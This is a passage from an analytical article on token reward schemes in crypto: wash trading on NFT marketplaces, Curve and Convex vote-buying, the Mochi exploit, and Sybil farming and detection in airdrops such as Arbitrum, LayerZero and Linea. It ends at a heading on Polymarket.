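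Lower fees probably attracted some honest traders. Pedro Herrera, an analyst at the data firm DappRadar, told Fortune (2022) that sellers of expensive NFTs could save one or two ether by using LooksRare instead of OpenSea. By autumn 2022, X2Y2 had about 18% of organic volume (trading that passed Delphi Digital's wash trading filter), compared with 3% for LooksRare. The filter lets through trades in royalty-free collections, so the 18% may include some wash trades. When a marketplace pays for volume, low fees attract honest traders but also make wash trading cheaper.

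The token rewards seem to have done little for LooksRare or X2Y2. Delphi Digital found that organic volume on both marketplaces did not follow the rewards. It was highest in April 2022, when several popular new collections came out. Addresses that had wash traded at least once collected 76% of the rewards on LooksRare and 89% on X2Y2. X2Y2 closed in April 2025, according to The Block's *NFT marketplace X2Y2 to shut down amid dwindling trading volume* (2025). LOOKS tokens had a total value of $7 billion at their peak, and DefiLlama now puts that value at about $48,000.

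### Blur and rewards for offers

Blur, a marketplace for professional traders that opened in 2022, rewarded offers instead of completed trades. Users earned future tokens for bidding on NFTs and listing their own. Anyone could accept these offers, so faking them was much riskier than faking trades.

Suppose NFTs in some collection sell for $9,000 and a farmer bids $10,000 to collect more points. Every owner now has a reason to sell to him, and he loses about $1,000 on each NFT he buys. If he lists an NFT for $8,000, somebody will buy it and he loses another $1,000. He can't reach a high score by inventing prices, as the LooksRare traders did, because strangers can trade with him at those prices.

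This protection works only for offers near the market price. A listing at $1 million exposes its owner to no risk, so a marketplace has to judge which offers somebody might accept. To do this, X2Y2 originally proposed in its launch announcement to weight each listing by its estimated chance of selling, using the NFT's previous price and how often its collection had traded recently. A few wash trades can fake both, so the formula would have brought the old problem back in a milder form.

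A farmer's best strategy is to bid just below the highest offer, where he earns points but seldom has to buy. The dYdX market makers did something similar when they placed large orders where few traders would reach them. If someone does sell to the farmer, he wants to resell the NFT quickly, perhaps to another farmer. The bids are still useful because an owner in a hurry can sell to one immediately. *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024) argues more generally that people who come only for the reward may still supply liquidity or goods that regular customers value. But such bidders can withdraw when prices start to fall, which is when sellers need them most.

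Blur had 28% of the Ethereum NFT market in November 2022, according to Consensys' *The State of NFT Markets November 2022* (2022). *Empowering Visual Artists with Tokenized Digital Assets with NFTs* (2024) reports that Blur soon passed OpenSea in volume and attributes this to low fees, speed and better trading tools, so the rewards don't fully explain Blur's growth.

Niu and colleagues flagged 29.9% of Blur's volume as wash trading, about a third of the share they found on LooksRare. They list Blur as a marketplace without rewards, but it did reward offers, though not completed trades. Some of the flagged volume may come from people who hoped that trading would also earn them tokens. Some may come from farmers selling to one another's bids, since an NFT traded within a small group of professionals can return to an earlier owner without collusion. The comparison with LooksRare suggests that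 rewarding offers instead of trades greatly reduced wash trading, but Blur also differed in its fees and customers.

OpenSea later also introduced points for listings and bids. After users complained, it paused them and gave points for buying and holding NFTs instead, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenSea ends XP rewards for listing & bidding due to community backlash*.

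## Curve and Convex: rewards directed by locked votes

Curve, an exchange that specialises in trades between stablecoins, tried to give farmers a lasting stake in its success when it launched its CRV token in August 2020. Only people who locked their CRV could vote on which pools earned rewards, and longer locks gave them more votes.

### How vote-escrow works

The arrangement is called vote-escrow. A holder locks CRV for anything from a week to four years and cannot sell or transfer it in the meantime. Curve Finance's *Curve DAO* gives the holder's votes as

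w = a × t / t_max

where a is the number of tokens locked, t is the time left on the lock and t_max is four years. If Ana locks 1,000 CRV for four years, she starts with 1,000 votes. She has 750 after one year, 250 after three, and none when she gets her tokens back. Ben, who locks 1,000 CRV for a week, starts with about five.

Curve creates new CRV on a fixed schedule and divides it among pools in proportion to the votes each receives. Each pool's share goes to its depositors. Voters can move their votes between pools, but new totals take effect only once a week. People who lock CRV also receive a share of Curve's trading fees.

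Finally, lockers earn a larger reward on their own deposits, called a boost. If Ana has deposited b in a pool of total size S, and all lockers together have W votes, Curve calculates her reward as if her deposit were

b* = min(0.4b + 0.6S × w/W, b)

Suppose she has $10,000 in a $100 million pool, and there are 500 million votes in all.

| Ana's votes | Deposit counted for rewards | Reward compared with no votes |
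| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $4,000 | 1× |
| 25,000 | $7,000 | 1.75× |
| 50,000 | $10,000 | 2.5× |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | 2.5× |

She gets the full boost once her share of all votes equals her share of the pool, here 0.01%. At 89 cents per CRV, roughly what one large buyer paid in 2022 and early 2023, the 50,000 votes she needs would cost $44,000, more than four times her deposit.

Curve Finance said the boost was meant to draw people into governance and create "stickiness for liquidity". But the lock applies only to CRV. Ana can withdraw her $10,000 from the pool at any time, and the only thing keeping her there is that her boost is worth nothing elsewhere.

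### How Convex made locked votes tradable

Curve's designers foresaw that someone might lock CRV through a smart contract and then sell shares in the contract, so they barred contracts from locking unless Curve had put them on an approved list. By March 2023 the list had nine entries, and the largest was Convex, which had launched in May 2021.

According to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Convex Finance* (2026), Convex locks its customers' CRV permanently and gives them a token called cvxCRV in exchange, which they can sell if they want to leave. People with deposits on Curve can also place them through Convex and receive its boost without locking anything, and Convex takes 17% of what they earn.

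Pooling votes is efficient because the boost formula counts the same votes in every pool. With 45% of all votes, Convex gets the full boost on up to 45% of each Curve pool at the same time, while a person with one deposit uses their votes only once. Convex's deposits peaked at $22 billion in January 2022, according to DeFi Insights Hub's *What is Convex Finance?*

Convex let people who locked its own token, CVX, for at least 16 weeks decide how to cast its votes. The trading firm GSR calculated in *Curve Wars* (2022) that each locked CVX controlled the votes of 5.1 CRV in January 2022. By locking CVX for only 16 weeks, someone could therefore direct the votes of CRV that was locked for years.

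### The price of a vote

A company that issues a stablecoin wants a deep pool on Curve, so that holders can exchange the coin for others at close to a dollar. It can pay depositors directly, or it can pay voters to send CRV to its pool. Votium, a marketplace that opened in September 2021, handles payments to voters. A sponsor offers money for votes for a pool, and Votium divides it among the CVX holders who vote for that pool. Participants call these payments bribes.

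GSR counted $20 million of bribes, or 87 cents per locked CVX, in a two-week round around the start of 2022, and $15 million, or 59 cents per locked CVX, in the next. GSR estimated that each dollar of bribes at the time brought $2.05 in new CRV to the sponsor's pool, so bribing voters was cheaper than paying depositors.

Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, tracked the payments to March 2023, by which time Votium had distributed $248 million. They compared each pool's share of the bribes with its share of Convex's votes. The correlation was 0.88 over the first eight rounds and 0.99 after that. A pool received less than 0.8 times the share of votes that its bribes would predict in only one of 691 later results.

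Lloyd and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the bribes caused the votes, since some sponsors may have paid for votes they would have received anyway. But one would expect a nearly perfect match if voters looked for the highest payment per vote. If pool A offers $200,000 and pool B offers $100,000, the payment per vote is equal only when A has twice as many votes. The exceptions include 91 cases in which a pool received more than 1.2 times its predicted share. Of these, 79 involved Frax, a stablecoin issuer that owned a lot of CVX and presumably voted for its own pools.

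Frax was also the largest buyer, with 41% of all bribes. Lloyd and colleagues estimate that each of its votes cost 5.1 cents through locked CRV, 2.2 cents through locked CVX and 1.5 cents through bribes. (Their totals imply 3.6 cents for locked CRV, but the order stays the same.) These figures overstate the cost of locking a little, because Frax still owns the locked tokens but can't recover what it spent on bribes. If it could eventually sell its CVX for a third of what it paid, votes through CVX would cost about the same as votes through bribes.

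Bribes could pay voters much more than Curve's trading fees did. According to Curve Finance's *Five Years of Curve DAO*, one vote held from the launch until August 2025 would have earned about 52 cents in trading fees. The 59-cent round in January 2022 paid about 12 cents per CRV vote, so ten weeks (five rounds) at that rate would have paid more than five years of fees. That round was near the top of the market, however, and by March 2023 the total for a round had fallen to just over $3 million.

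### Mochi buys its way in

Bribes are cheap for a project that pays in a token it can create for free. In November 2021 a new project called Mochi paid such bribes to promote its stablecoin, USDM. *The Curve Emergency DAO has killed the USDM gauge*, a forum post by a Curve contributor known as Charlie, describes what happened.

1. Mochi paid voters in its own token, MOCHI, to direct CRV to a pool where USDM traded against established stablecoins. The rewards attracted deposits until the pool held about $100 million.
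2. Mochi's team created a large amount of MOCHI for itself and used it as collateral in Mochi's own lending system, at a price the team had set.
3. It borrowed 46 million USDM against this collateral and sold them in the Curve pool for DAI.
4. It used the proceeds to buy ether and then 1.05 million CVX, which it locked. It could now vote for more rewards to its own pool.

The pool's depositors were left with USDM in place of much of their other money. CoinDesk's *‘Curve Wars’ Heat Up* (2021) reported that a nine-person committee, the Emergency DAO, soon cut off the pool's rewards. Convex's voters later took away Mochi's voting power, according to Tally. The price of USDM collapsed, and one forum user put it at about 33 cents.

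Several people objected on the forum that the committee's announcement had set off a run on the pool, causing the losses the committee wanted to prevent. One user's figures from the ledger suggest that the announcement caused at most a small part of those losses. The pool had held about 102 million tokens representing other stablecoins. Before the rewards stopped, Mochi's sale had removed 45 million of these and other users had withdrawn 29.6 million, together nearly three quarters of the total.

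The critics had a stronger argument when they said that paying for votes was normal on Curve. After Mochi promised them an airdrop, voters on both Curve and Convex had overwhelmingly approved rewards for the USDM pool, apparently without any forum discussion. Long locks had not made these voters careful, since the same thread lists what they could have found beforehand, including that Mochi's team could take all the collateral behind USDM. Curve still relies on the committee for such cases, and Blockworks' *Token Transparency Curve* (2026) lists stopping a pool's rewards among the committee's few powers.

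### What the locks achieved

In March 2023, 46% of CRV was locked, with an average of 181 weeks remaining. Lloyd and colleagues interpret this as a high level of commitment. But Convex held 45% of the locked CRV. If it kept its locks near the maximum of 208 weeks, the rest averaged about 159, and some of the rest belonged to Convex's competitors, which pool locks in the same way. People who own claims on pooled tokens can sell those claims at any time, so the average mostly measures how long the tokens will stay locked, rather than how committed people are.

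Nobody had to lock deposits, and they did leave. Curve as a whole held $2.44 billion at the start of 2025, about a tenth of what Convex alone had held three years earlier, and $2.22 billion at the end of the year, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Curve Finance Reports Slight Increase in Trading Volume for 2025* (2026). Lower coin prices explain some of the fall, but not the fall in stablecoin deposits. Showing whether the money would have left even faster without vote-escrow would require a comparison with similar pools, of the kind ARDC made on Arbitrum. Curve Finance itself describes vote payments as a way to "rent" liquidity for a period, which suggests that this capital is about as mercenary as it is elsewhere.

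The best evidence on where the rewards went comes from PancakeSwap, which had adopted a similar system. *CAKE Tokenomics Proposal 3.0*, posted by sdcake.eth, argued for abolishing the votes because heavily bribed pools received over 40% of new CAKE tokens. PancakeSwap uses part of its trading fees to destroy CAKE, and these pools accounted for less than 2% of the CAKE destroyed. Per token of reward, the other pools therefore contributed more than 30 times as much. PancakeSwap's team was arguing for control over the rewards, so it had a reason to choose a measure that made the votes look bad, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

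The evidence for Curve is less direct. *Liquid Staking Tokens in Automated Market Makers* (Gogol, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) studied large Curve and Uniswap pools that trade ether against tokens representing staked ether. Fees usually made up for divergence loss, but in most pools depositors would have earned more by staking all their ether. Such pools probably need rewards to keep their deposits, whoever directs the rewards.

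Voting power also became concentrated. In August 2025 Convex had 52.7% of Curve's votes, and the similar services Stake DAO and Yearn had 14.7% and 10.5%. DEXTools' *What Is Convex Finance?* (2026) puts Convex at about 49% in May 2026. Many holders share control of Convex's votes, which makes it less of a monopoly: 1,124 addresses voted on how to use them in the period that Lloyd and colleagues studied. However, three of five keyholders must sign before Convex's votes reach Curve. Blockworks lists the operator of Votium and a representative of Frax among the five.

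The rewards led people to vote on rewards, but on little else. Of 9,551 addresses with locked CRV, 27% had voted on how to divide the tokens. An average of 24 addresses took part in votes on which pools should be eligible, such as the one that admitted USDM.

In December 2025, Curve's voters rejected a $6.2 million grant to the company that develops its software, by 54% to 46%. Addresses linked to Convex and Yearn cast nearly 90% of the votes against, according to The Defiant's *Curve DAO Rejects $6.2 Million Swiss Stake Funding Proposal*. All other votes were roughly eight to one in favour. When the company asked for money again in 2026, it settled on the amount "after discussing the proposal with the biggest voters", according to *Swiss Stake Mid-Term Review and Grant Extension Proposal*.

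### Is vote-buying an efficient market?

Curve Finance defends bribes as a way to put "a clear price on influence" and let rewards move each week to where someone wants them. An issuer knows better than a committee how badly it needs a deep pool, and it has to back its opinion with money. The deposits it attracts are also real. Frax's main pool, for example, became the second largest on Curve.

Critics reply that the market undid the purpose of the lock. Lloyd and colleagues say that fortnightly votes that follow bribes have effectively replaced four-year commitments. Some sponsors were unhappy too. Angle, which issued a euro stablecoin, wrote in *Bribes Efficiency* that most of the Angle tokens being dumped on the market came from its bribes on Convex. It wanted to know whether it could stop paying the bribes.

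The argument depends on whether the pool with the highest bribe is also the best one for Curve. Suppose that sending all of a week's CRV to a busy pool would raise lockers' fee income by $1 million, while the sponsor of a quiet pool offers $200,000 for the same votes. Lockers as a group would earn more by refusing the bribe. But a voter with 1% of the votes would add only $10,000 to fee income by choosing the busy pool, and he would receive 1% of that, or $100. If he votes for the quiet pool instead, his share of the bribe is at least $2,000. Every small voter faces the same choice, so the quiet pool gets the CRV and lockers as a group are $800,000 worse off.

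A longer lock would not help, because it makes a voter wait longer for his share of Curve's success without making that share any larger. The defenders are right that buying votes is not gaming in the way that wash trading is, since the deposits are usable. But the vote was also a proxy metric, meant to measure which pools committed owners thought would make Curve more valuable. Once the bribes began, it mainly measured what sponsors would pay. In that sense the critics are right that the gaming moved from deposits to governance.

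### Paying voters from the fees of their pools

Solidly, a later exchange whose code many others copied, gives each pool's trading fees to the people who voted for it. Depositors receive new tokens instead. This gives voters a reason to choose pools with a lot of trading, according to OpenZeppelin's (2023) examination of Thena, an exchange of this type.

Bribes are still allowed, but they have to compete with fees. If pool A earns $100,000 a week in fees, and pool B earns $10,000 and has a sponsor who adds $40,000, voters will split two to one in favour of A. B still gets a third of the rewards with a tenth of A's fees. If voters received only bribes, B would get all the rewards. A sponsor could also trade with itself to raise B's fees, but those fees would go to B's voters, so this costs as much as a bribe, minus any fees the sponsor gets back by voting for B itself.

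Fees are an imperfect guide, since a pool that already trades heavily may not need more deposits. Many of these exchanges also give lockers extra tokens (rebases) so that new issuance doesn't shrink their share of the votes. Nansen's *The Resurgence of Solidly Forks* warns that projects could exploit this protection to direct rewards to uneconomic pools, and notes that one exchange, Equalizer, had dropped rebases.

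The largest test is Aerodrome, where voters receive all the revenue of the pools they choose. In the second quarter of 2026, it issued $21.9 million in tokens as rewards and had a net deficit of $6.6 million, according to Blockworks, so revenue covered about 70% of the rewards. The deficit was about two thirds smaller than a year earlier, and a record 47,055 holders had locked tokens. Aerodrome has been merging with its sister exchange Velodrome to form Aero, which ranked first among exchanges on the Base and Optimism blockchains in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Aero Holds No. 1 Spots on Base and Optimism DEX Charts* (2026).

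Other projects have given up on locked votes. PancakeSwap ended its reward votes on 23 April 2025 (PancakeSwap's *veCAKE Sunset*), and its team took over the allocation, planning to favour high-volume pools. Cakepie, a service that pooled CAKE votes, had argued on the *CAKE Tokenomics Proposal 3.0* forum page for capping rewards to low-volume pools and paying voters from fees instead. According to Blockworks' *PancakeSwap veCAKE gets sliced in new proposal*, Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, called PancakeSwap's change a "governance attack" because insiders could vote to release their own locked tokens.

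In January 2026, Pendle, a protocol for trading future yields, announced that it would replace its multi-year locks with a 14-day withdrawal period and let an algorithm allocate rewards. Jaupi, in *Pendle Sparks Debate With veTokenomics Phase-Out Plan*, reports that only 20% of Pendle's tokens were locked and that the team expected to cut rewards by about 30%. Egorov called the change a mistake too. Even Aerodrome planned to replace its weekly votes with a system called Predictive Allocation in July 2026.

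## Airdrops: rewards per account

An airdrop distributes tokens to accounts that meet certain criteria for past activity, and it often pays every qualifying account at least a minimum amount. A person with ten accounts can then earn ten times as much as a person with one, whereas splitting 1,000 locked CRV among ten accounts on Curve leaves the holder with the same number of votes. Accounts that one person controls but presents as different people are called Sybil accounts.

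Bonuses outside crypto have the same weakness. *Platform Building with Fake Users* cites someone who used 487 accounts to collect $194,800, or $400 per account, from the referral programme of DoorDash, a delivery company.

### Uniswap's surprise

In September 2020, Uniswap gave 400 UNI, then worth about $1,200, to every address that had used it before the start of that month, regardless of how much the address had traded. DeFi Rate's *Uniswap Launches UNI Governance Token With Community Airdrop* counts 251,534 such addresses, so this part of the airdrop was worth about $300 million. According to a post on Uniswap's forum, *Requirements & How to claim your 400 UNI*, the recipients included about 12,000 addresses that had only submitted failed transactions. Anyone who had used several wallets could claim 400 UNI for each.

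The rule was crude, but Uniswap announced it about two weeks after the cut-off date, so nobody could open accounts in response. This could only work once, because any popular service without a token now looked like it might pay its past users later, and using it from many accounts became a cheap bet. The hope of an airdrop later drew traders to Aster and to the prediction market Polymarket. By mid-2023, according to ForkLog, the analytics firm X-explore and the journalist Colin Wu had found 34,547 addresses of airdrop hunters, which had earned an average of $9,384 each.

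### Optimism and Arbitrum set criteria

Optimism, a low-cost blockchain like Arbitrum, airdropped its token in 2022. More than 260,000 addresses qualified under what Nansen's *Airdrop Report* calls relatively easy criteria. By then, farmers had qualified for several airdrops simply by moving a small sum to a new chain (bridging) and making a few trades. Optimism disqualified more than 17,000 wallets, 6.83% of those eligible, as suspected Sybils, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero tells sybil farmers to out themselves or face airdrop exclusion*.

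Nansen's late-2022 report was a guide for farmers. In it, Nansen listed services that might soon issue tokens, including Arbitrum, zkSync and LayerZero, and suggested ways to qualify. For one bridge, it recommended meeting the criteria that another bridge, Hop, had published for an earlier airdrop, which were at least two transfers and a total of $1,000. Farmers could therefore use the criteria for one airdrop to guess the criteria for later ones.

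Arbitrum then worked with Nansen on the criteria for receiving its ARB token, whose holders later funded the grants to exchanges. Nansen's *An on-chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* explains that wallets earned points for activity up to 6 February 2023 and needed at least three to qualify. The thresholds were higher than a typical wallet's activity. For example, a wallet earned a point for using Arbitrum in two different months, but the median wallet had used it in only one. Someone could qualify by bridging coins to Arbitrum, making more than ten transactions over two months and keeping some balance.

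The scheme also deducted points from wallets that made all their transactions within 48 hours and, separately, from those that held less than 0.005 ether and had used no more than one smart contract, according to the security firm Beosin (2023). More than a million wallets had been active for less than two days, according to The Block's *Arbitrum airdrop strategy*.

These rules caught farmers who rushed. But a program can spread ten transactions over two months as easily as over two days, so the rules made faking only slightly harder for anyone who started early. ChainCatcher's *Arbitrum Airdrop Research* (2023), which presents an analysis by X-explore and Wu, describes 1,001 recipient addresses that had each withdrawn about $4 of ether from the exchange FTX over two days in June 2022. Together they received 1.04 million ARB, worth about $1.4 million at the launch-day price of $1.38.

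The payment schedule also favoured small accounts. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023) report in *Airdrops* that the smallest payment was 625 ARB and the largest 10,250 ARB. Seventeen accounts that barely qualified therefore earned more in total than the most active account on the chain.

### How clustering finds related accounts

Most Sybil detection starts from the fact that every new account has to get ether from somewhere to pay transaction fees. Arbitrum's documentation, *Sybil detection*, describes a graph like the one Chaos Labs used for dYdX, but built from transfers between accounts instead of trades. A second graph includes only the first transfer of ether into each account and the last transfer out, since a farmer has to fund his accounts and will usually want to empty them afterwards.

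A program splits each graph into groups of connected accounts, then breaks up the largest groups with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for sets of accounts with more transfers among themselves than chance would produce. Analysts then look for groups of more than 20 accounts that pass money among themselves, share a funding source or behave alike.

In *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, Liu and Zhu (2022) measure how alike two accounts behave. They list each account's actions in order and pair each action with every later one. The similarity of two accounts is the number of pairs they share divided by the number of distinct pairs in either list. Suppose one account sends coins, adds liquidity and stakes, which gives three pairs. Another does the same but converts some coins in between, which gives six pairs, including the first account's three. Their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. An extra random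 action therefore lowers the score but doesn't completely hide the resemblance.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence by itself, because many honest beginners follow the same online tutorial. Liu and Zhu therefore search each group of similar accounts for two funding patterns: a star, in which one account sends coins to all the others, and a chain, in which each account finishes its tasks and passes its remaining coins to the next. They tested the method on Hop's airdrop, in which Hop's team had flagged 10,253 of 43,058 eligible addresses. In one star, five accounts had each transferred 0.9942, 0.9995, 0.9982 and 0.9982 tokens, in that order, between the same two blockchains.

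### How many of Arbitrum's recipients were Sybils?

Arbitrum's filter removed about 135,000 addresses and left 625,143 eligible, out of roughly 2.3 million that had bridged coins to the chain. X-explore then ran the Louvain algorithm on 624,136 of the recipient addresses and found that 279,328 of them, or 45%, belonged to groups whose members often sent money to one another. These groups received 48% of the tokens. The claim that nearly half of the recipient addresses belonged to people with several addresses is based on this analysis.

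The 45% is not an estimate of fraud, because the addresses formed more than 60,000 groups averaging fewer than five members, and many of these were probably one person's ordinary wallets or friends who sent each other money. Under a stricter test, which required either a large group or strong evidence from other blockchains, X-explore counted 148,595 Sybil addresses, or 24% of recipients, with 21.8% of the tokens. If that count and Arbitrum's are both right, the filter caught slightly less than half of the Sybils.

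Farmers evaded Arbitrum's graph of connected accounts in several ways. Arbitrum had to leave exchanges, bridges and smart contracts out of the graph, because otherwise everyone who had ever withdrawn coins from Binance would appear connected. Farmers therefore funded their accounts through exchanges and bridges. One used a smart contract to send 0.0005 ether to each of 1,274 addresses. Another waited until after the cut-off date to combine the money from 198 accounts. X-explore found the exchange-funded groups by looking for hundreds of nearly identical withdrawals within a few days, but a farmer can avoid this test by varying the amounts.

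### Confessions and bounties at LayerZero

On 1 May 2024, LayerZero, a service that connects blockchains, recorded the activity of about six million user wallets for an airdrop. It wanted to reward "durable users", but farmers had been expecting its token since at least 2022, when Nansen noted that 34.6% of transactions on one LayerZero bridge were for less than $10.

On 3 May, LayerZero offered to let farmers keep 15% of their tokens if they reported their own Sybil addresses within two weeks. Those it caught later would get nothing. A farmer who expects to be caught with probability p can expect to keep (1 − p) of the full amount by staying silent, so confessing yields more only if p is above 85%. By 13 May, farmers had reported up to 100,000 addresses, according to ForkLog.

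LayerZero then offered a bounty. Under the rules in its *Sybil report*, anyone who exposed a Sybil address received 10% of the tokens intended for that address. The bounty attracted people who knew farmers' methods, but it also gave them an incentive to accuse honest users, so LayerZero had to check the evidence.

Invezz's *LayerZero flags over 800k sybil addresses in airdrop farming crackdown* (2024) reports that LayerZero cut its list of Sybil addresses from two million to 803,093 as it refined its criteria. The final airdrop went to 1.28 million wallets. LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, estimated that about a million of the six million addresses were Sybils and that excluding them had saved almost 10 million tokens, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero announces 1.28 million wallets are eligible airdrop*. That is about ten tokens per Sybil address, so many of these addresses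 would probably have earned little if included.

Messias and colleagues describe a farmer on zkSync with more than 20,000 accounts who set up a fake exchange and a fake airdrop to make the accounts look active before the real airdrop. The accounts traded a token that nobody else used. A farmer who owns the exchange can pay its trading fees to himself, which leaves the network's transaction fees as the main cost.

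### The cost of excluding honest users

Linea, another low-cost chain, checked identities before its 2025 airdrop, whose code Consensys Diligence reviewed in *Linea Token and Airdrop Contracts* (2025). Users had to pass a "proof of humanity" check to show that a real person controlled the account. Nansen then ran a clustering analysis on the 1,297,203 addresses that had passed. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* reports that the first version of the analysis flagged 654,443 of them, just over 50%.

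Many of these addresses belonged to casual farmers or to people who had several wallets for ordinary reasons. Nansen raised its thresholds to catch mainly automated operations, typically with around 20 linked wallets, and the count fell to 516,960, or 40%. The 137,483 addresses no longer flagged had not themselves changed. Linea also opened a website where people could dispute their exclusion.

Either hundreds of thousands of Sybil accounts had passed the identity check, or the clustering was still flagging many real people. Messias and colleagues point out that many projects rely on the same few identity services, so a farmer who finds a way past one can reuse it in several airdrops.

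When the total number of tokens is fixed, missing a Sybil and wrongly excluding an honest user misdirect the same number of tokens, but the second error puts the whole loss on one person. Suppose a million accounts share a billion tokens equally. A Sybil that the filter misses takes 1,000 tokens, which reduces everyone else's share by about a thousandth of a token. An honest user who is wrongly excluded loses 1,000 tokens, and the project may lose a user. This is a good reason to accept some Sybils, but if a project tolerates small groups of accounts, farmers can learn how large a group they can safely run.

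Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody has a reliable list of who owns which account. Li, Chen and Cai (2026) add in *From Slang to Standards* that researchers have had no agreed definition of an airdrop hunter, so one study may count a person as a hunter while another considers the same person legitimate. The experts they surveyed said that important signs of a hunter include opening many wallets at once, scripted trading and quickly gathering the rewards in one place. They also recommended looking for evidence that a user is legitimate, such as years of natural activity or a varied collection of valuable assets.

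### What recipients did afterwards

Messias and colleagues followed the tokens from nine airdrops. The share of tokens that recipients sent to an exchange in their first transfer ranged from 14% for dYdX to 66% for the staking service Lido. It was 48% for Optimism, 44% for Uniswap and 29% for Arbitrum. They conclude that recipients quickly sold most of the tokens, but the share was above half in only two of the nine airdrops, one of which, Lido's, had 516 recipients.

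For Arbitrum, the measure probably misses many sales by farmers, who often collected their tokens in one wallet before selling. ChainCatcher mentions one address that gathered 2.1 million ARB from more than 1,200 others. But honest users may also sell, so a sale doesn't prove that someone was farming.

Continued use is a better test. An analysis cited in *Platform Building with Fake Users* found that about half the recipients of Uniswap's airdrop stopped using Uniswap within a month. After Arbitrum's airdrop, the number of active addresses stayed 50% above its earlier level, but transactions per address fell by more than a quarter. Other chains grew as much without an airdrop at the time, including zkSync, where people were still hoping for one. Deposits on Arbitrum rose by more than 50% and stayed up, although the airdrop had rewarded only activity before February. Messias and colleagues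 had no control group for deposits, so other causes may explain part of that rise.

Farmers' motives are easier to see in the records of a loyalty programme. *Quest Love* (Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) studies an unnamed blockchain company that gave users points for small tasks called quests. Some 1.2 million addresses completed quests 80 million times during 2024. Then the company announced an airdrop and said it had already recorded the activity that would count towards it. Completions fell by 29.5% immediately and by 93.5% over about eleven weeks.

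Al-Chami and Clark calculate a retention rate of −0.183% for this period. The rate can be negative because their formula subtracts all newcomers, even those who have already left, from the number of users at the end, then divides by the number at the start. True retention was therefore somewhat higher, but it can't have been high if almost all the activity disappeared.

The company also varied the quests, partly at the researchers' suggestion:

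- It required accounts to hold about $10 to complete one quest. Completions fell from 268,104 to 23,923, or by 91%. When it removed the requirement, they more than doubled.
- It added a reward of 10 cents in tokens to a quest that about 3,500 addresses usually completed. Completions rose to 44,196, then returned to their old level when the reward ended.
- It offered a token reward for another quest that cost more to complete than the reward was worth. Completions did not rise at all.

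A $10 minimum balance costs an honest user very little, because he keeps the money. A farmer with 10,000 accounts needs $100,000, unless he can move the same $10 from one account to the next. Al-Chami and Clark suggest requiring users to hold the balance for days or weeks, which would prevent this reuse. However, they could not tell bots from people, and some of those who dropped out may have been real users with less than $10.

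Investors want accurate user numbers when they buy into a project but may be happy with inflated ones when they sell, so the project may not look too hard for airdrop farmers.

### When fake users are useful

*Platform Building with Fake Users*, by Hanna Halaburda, Benjamin Livshits and Aviv Yaish, asks when a project would do better to let farmers in. In its model, each account can complete one rewarded task, and A is the number of tasks completed. The platform pays a fixed amount r for each task and also divides a pool Ω equally among them, so each account receives

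r + Ω / A

Suppose first that each account earns a fixed reward r, rather than a share of a pool, and costs a farmer c. If r is less than c, no farmer enters. If r is more than c, every additional account is profitable, so farmers keep adding them without limit. If r equals c, farmers break even and any number of accounts is possible. A fixed reward therefore can't be set to attract a particular number of farmed accounts, such as 50,000. Uniswap's 400 UNI per address was a fixed reward, and it was protected from farmers only because they didn't expect it.

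A pool limits entry because each new account reduces the payment to all the others, as in the wash trading contest. Farmers stop entering when r + Ω/A = c, which gives

A = Ω / (c − r)

A pool of $1 million with no fixed payment and a cost of $20 attracts 50,000 accounts.

Under the model's initial assumption, the task costs honest users more than it costs farmers. Once farmers have pushed the payment down to their own cost, honest users stop doing the task and farmers collect the whole pool. The pool is wasted if the task is useless. But if the task is useful, such as supplying liquidity, the platform has bought it from the cheapest supplier, and honest users benefit even though they receive no reward.

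In the paper's numerical example, the platform is worth v(A) = 1.2 + 1.2(1 − e^−A) to a user it suits perfectly, and up to 1 less to others. The platform charges the access fee that earns it the most. The table compares no screening with perfect screening, which lets only honest users do the tasks.

| Who supplies the tasks | Cost per task | Tasks bought | Users who join | Platform's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
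| Honest users | 0.80 | 0 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Farmers | 0.20 | 1.79 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Honest users | 0.64 | 0.41 | 80% | 0.38 |
| Farmers | 0.16 | 2.01 | 100% | 0.92 |

In the first row, the first tasks would increase fee income by 0.72 each, less than the 0.80 they cost, so the platform buys none. With farmers, it buys 1.79 and the platform's value to users rises from 1.2 to 2.2. The fee doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, but users who would have joined anyway still gain 0.4 each. Perfect screening therefore makes both the platform and its users worse off.

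This result depends on several conditions:

- The task must help other users even if the person who did it never returns. Liquidity and listings can meet this condition. Sign-ups, logins and wash trades do not.
- The reward must come from a shared pool, or something else must limit the number of accounts.
- Farmers' work must be good enough for its price. If reviews by farmers are less useful than reviews by real customers, screening them out is worthwhile when the loss of quality is larger than the saving.
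- The tokens must not do harm in farmers' hands. Farmers may sell them quickly or vote against the interests of other holders, and the basic model leaves this out.

Most of the criteria in the airdrops above fail the first condition. Ten small transactions spread over two months don't help anyone else, so Arbitrum and LayerZero had good reason to screen accounts. Deposits do help other users, but a project can reward them per dollar deposited, as Uniswap did for its past liquidity providers, so that splitting a deposit among many accounts gains nothing.

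The paper's appendix assumes more realistic costs. An honest user can cheaply use the one account they already have, but a farmer can run extra accounts more cheaply than an honest user can. A small pool then keeps farmers out without any screening. If claiming costs each of half a million honest users less than $50, and a farmed account costs at least $50, a pool of up to $25 million attracts no farmers. Arbitrum's user airdrop was worth about $1.6 billion, or roughly $2,600 per recipient, probably far more than farmers spent on each account.

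## Polymarket and Aster: trading for tokens that are only expected

Airdrop hunters on Arbitrum and LayerZero could study the criteria of earlier airdrops. Those on Polymarket, a prediction market, had less information. In 2024 Polymarket had no token and had not announced one, yet some users were trading with themselves on a large scale. They apparently expected Polymarket to issue a token one day and distribute it according to past activity.

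People on Polymarket buy shares in the answer to a question, such as whether a team will win a championship. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a No share pays $1 if it is no. If Ana buys a Yes share for 60 cents while Ben buys the matching No share for 40 cents, the exchange holds their dollar until the result is known. Either of them can sell their share before then.

### Why fake trades cost almost nothing

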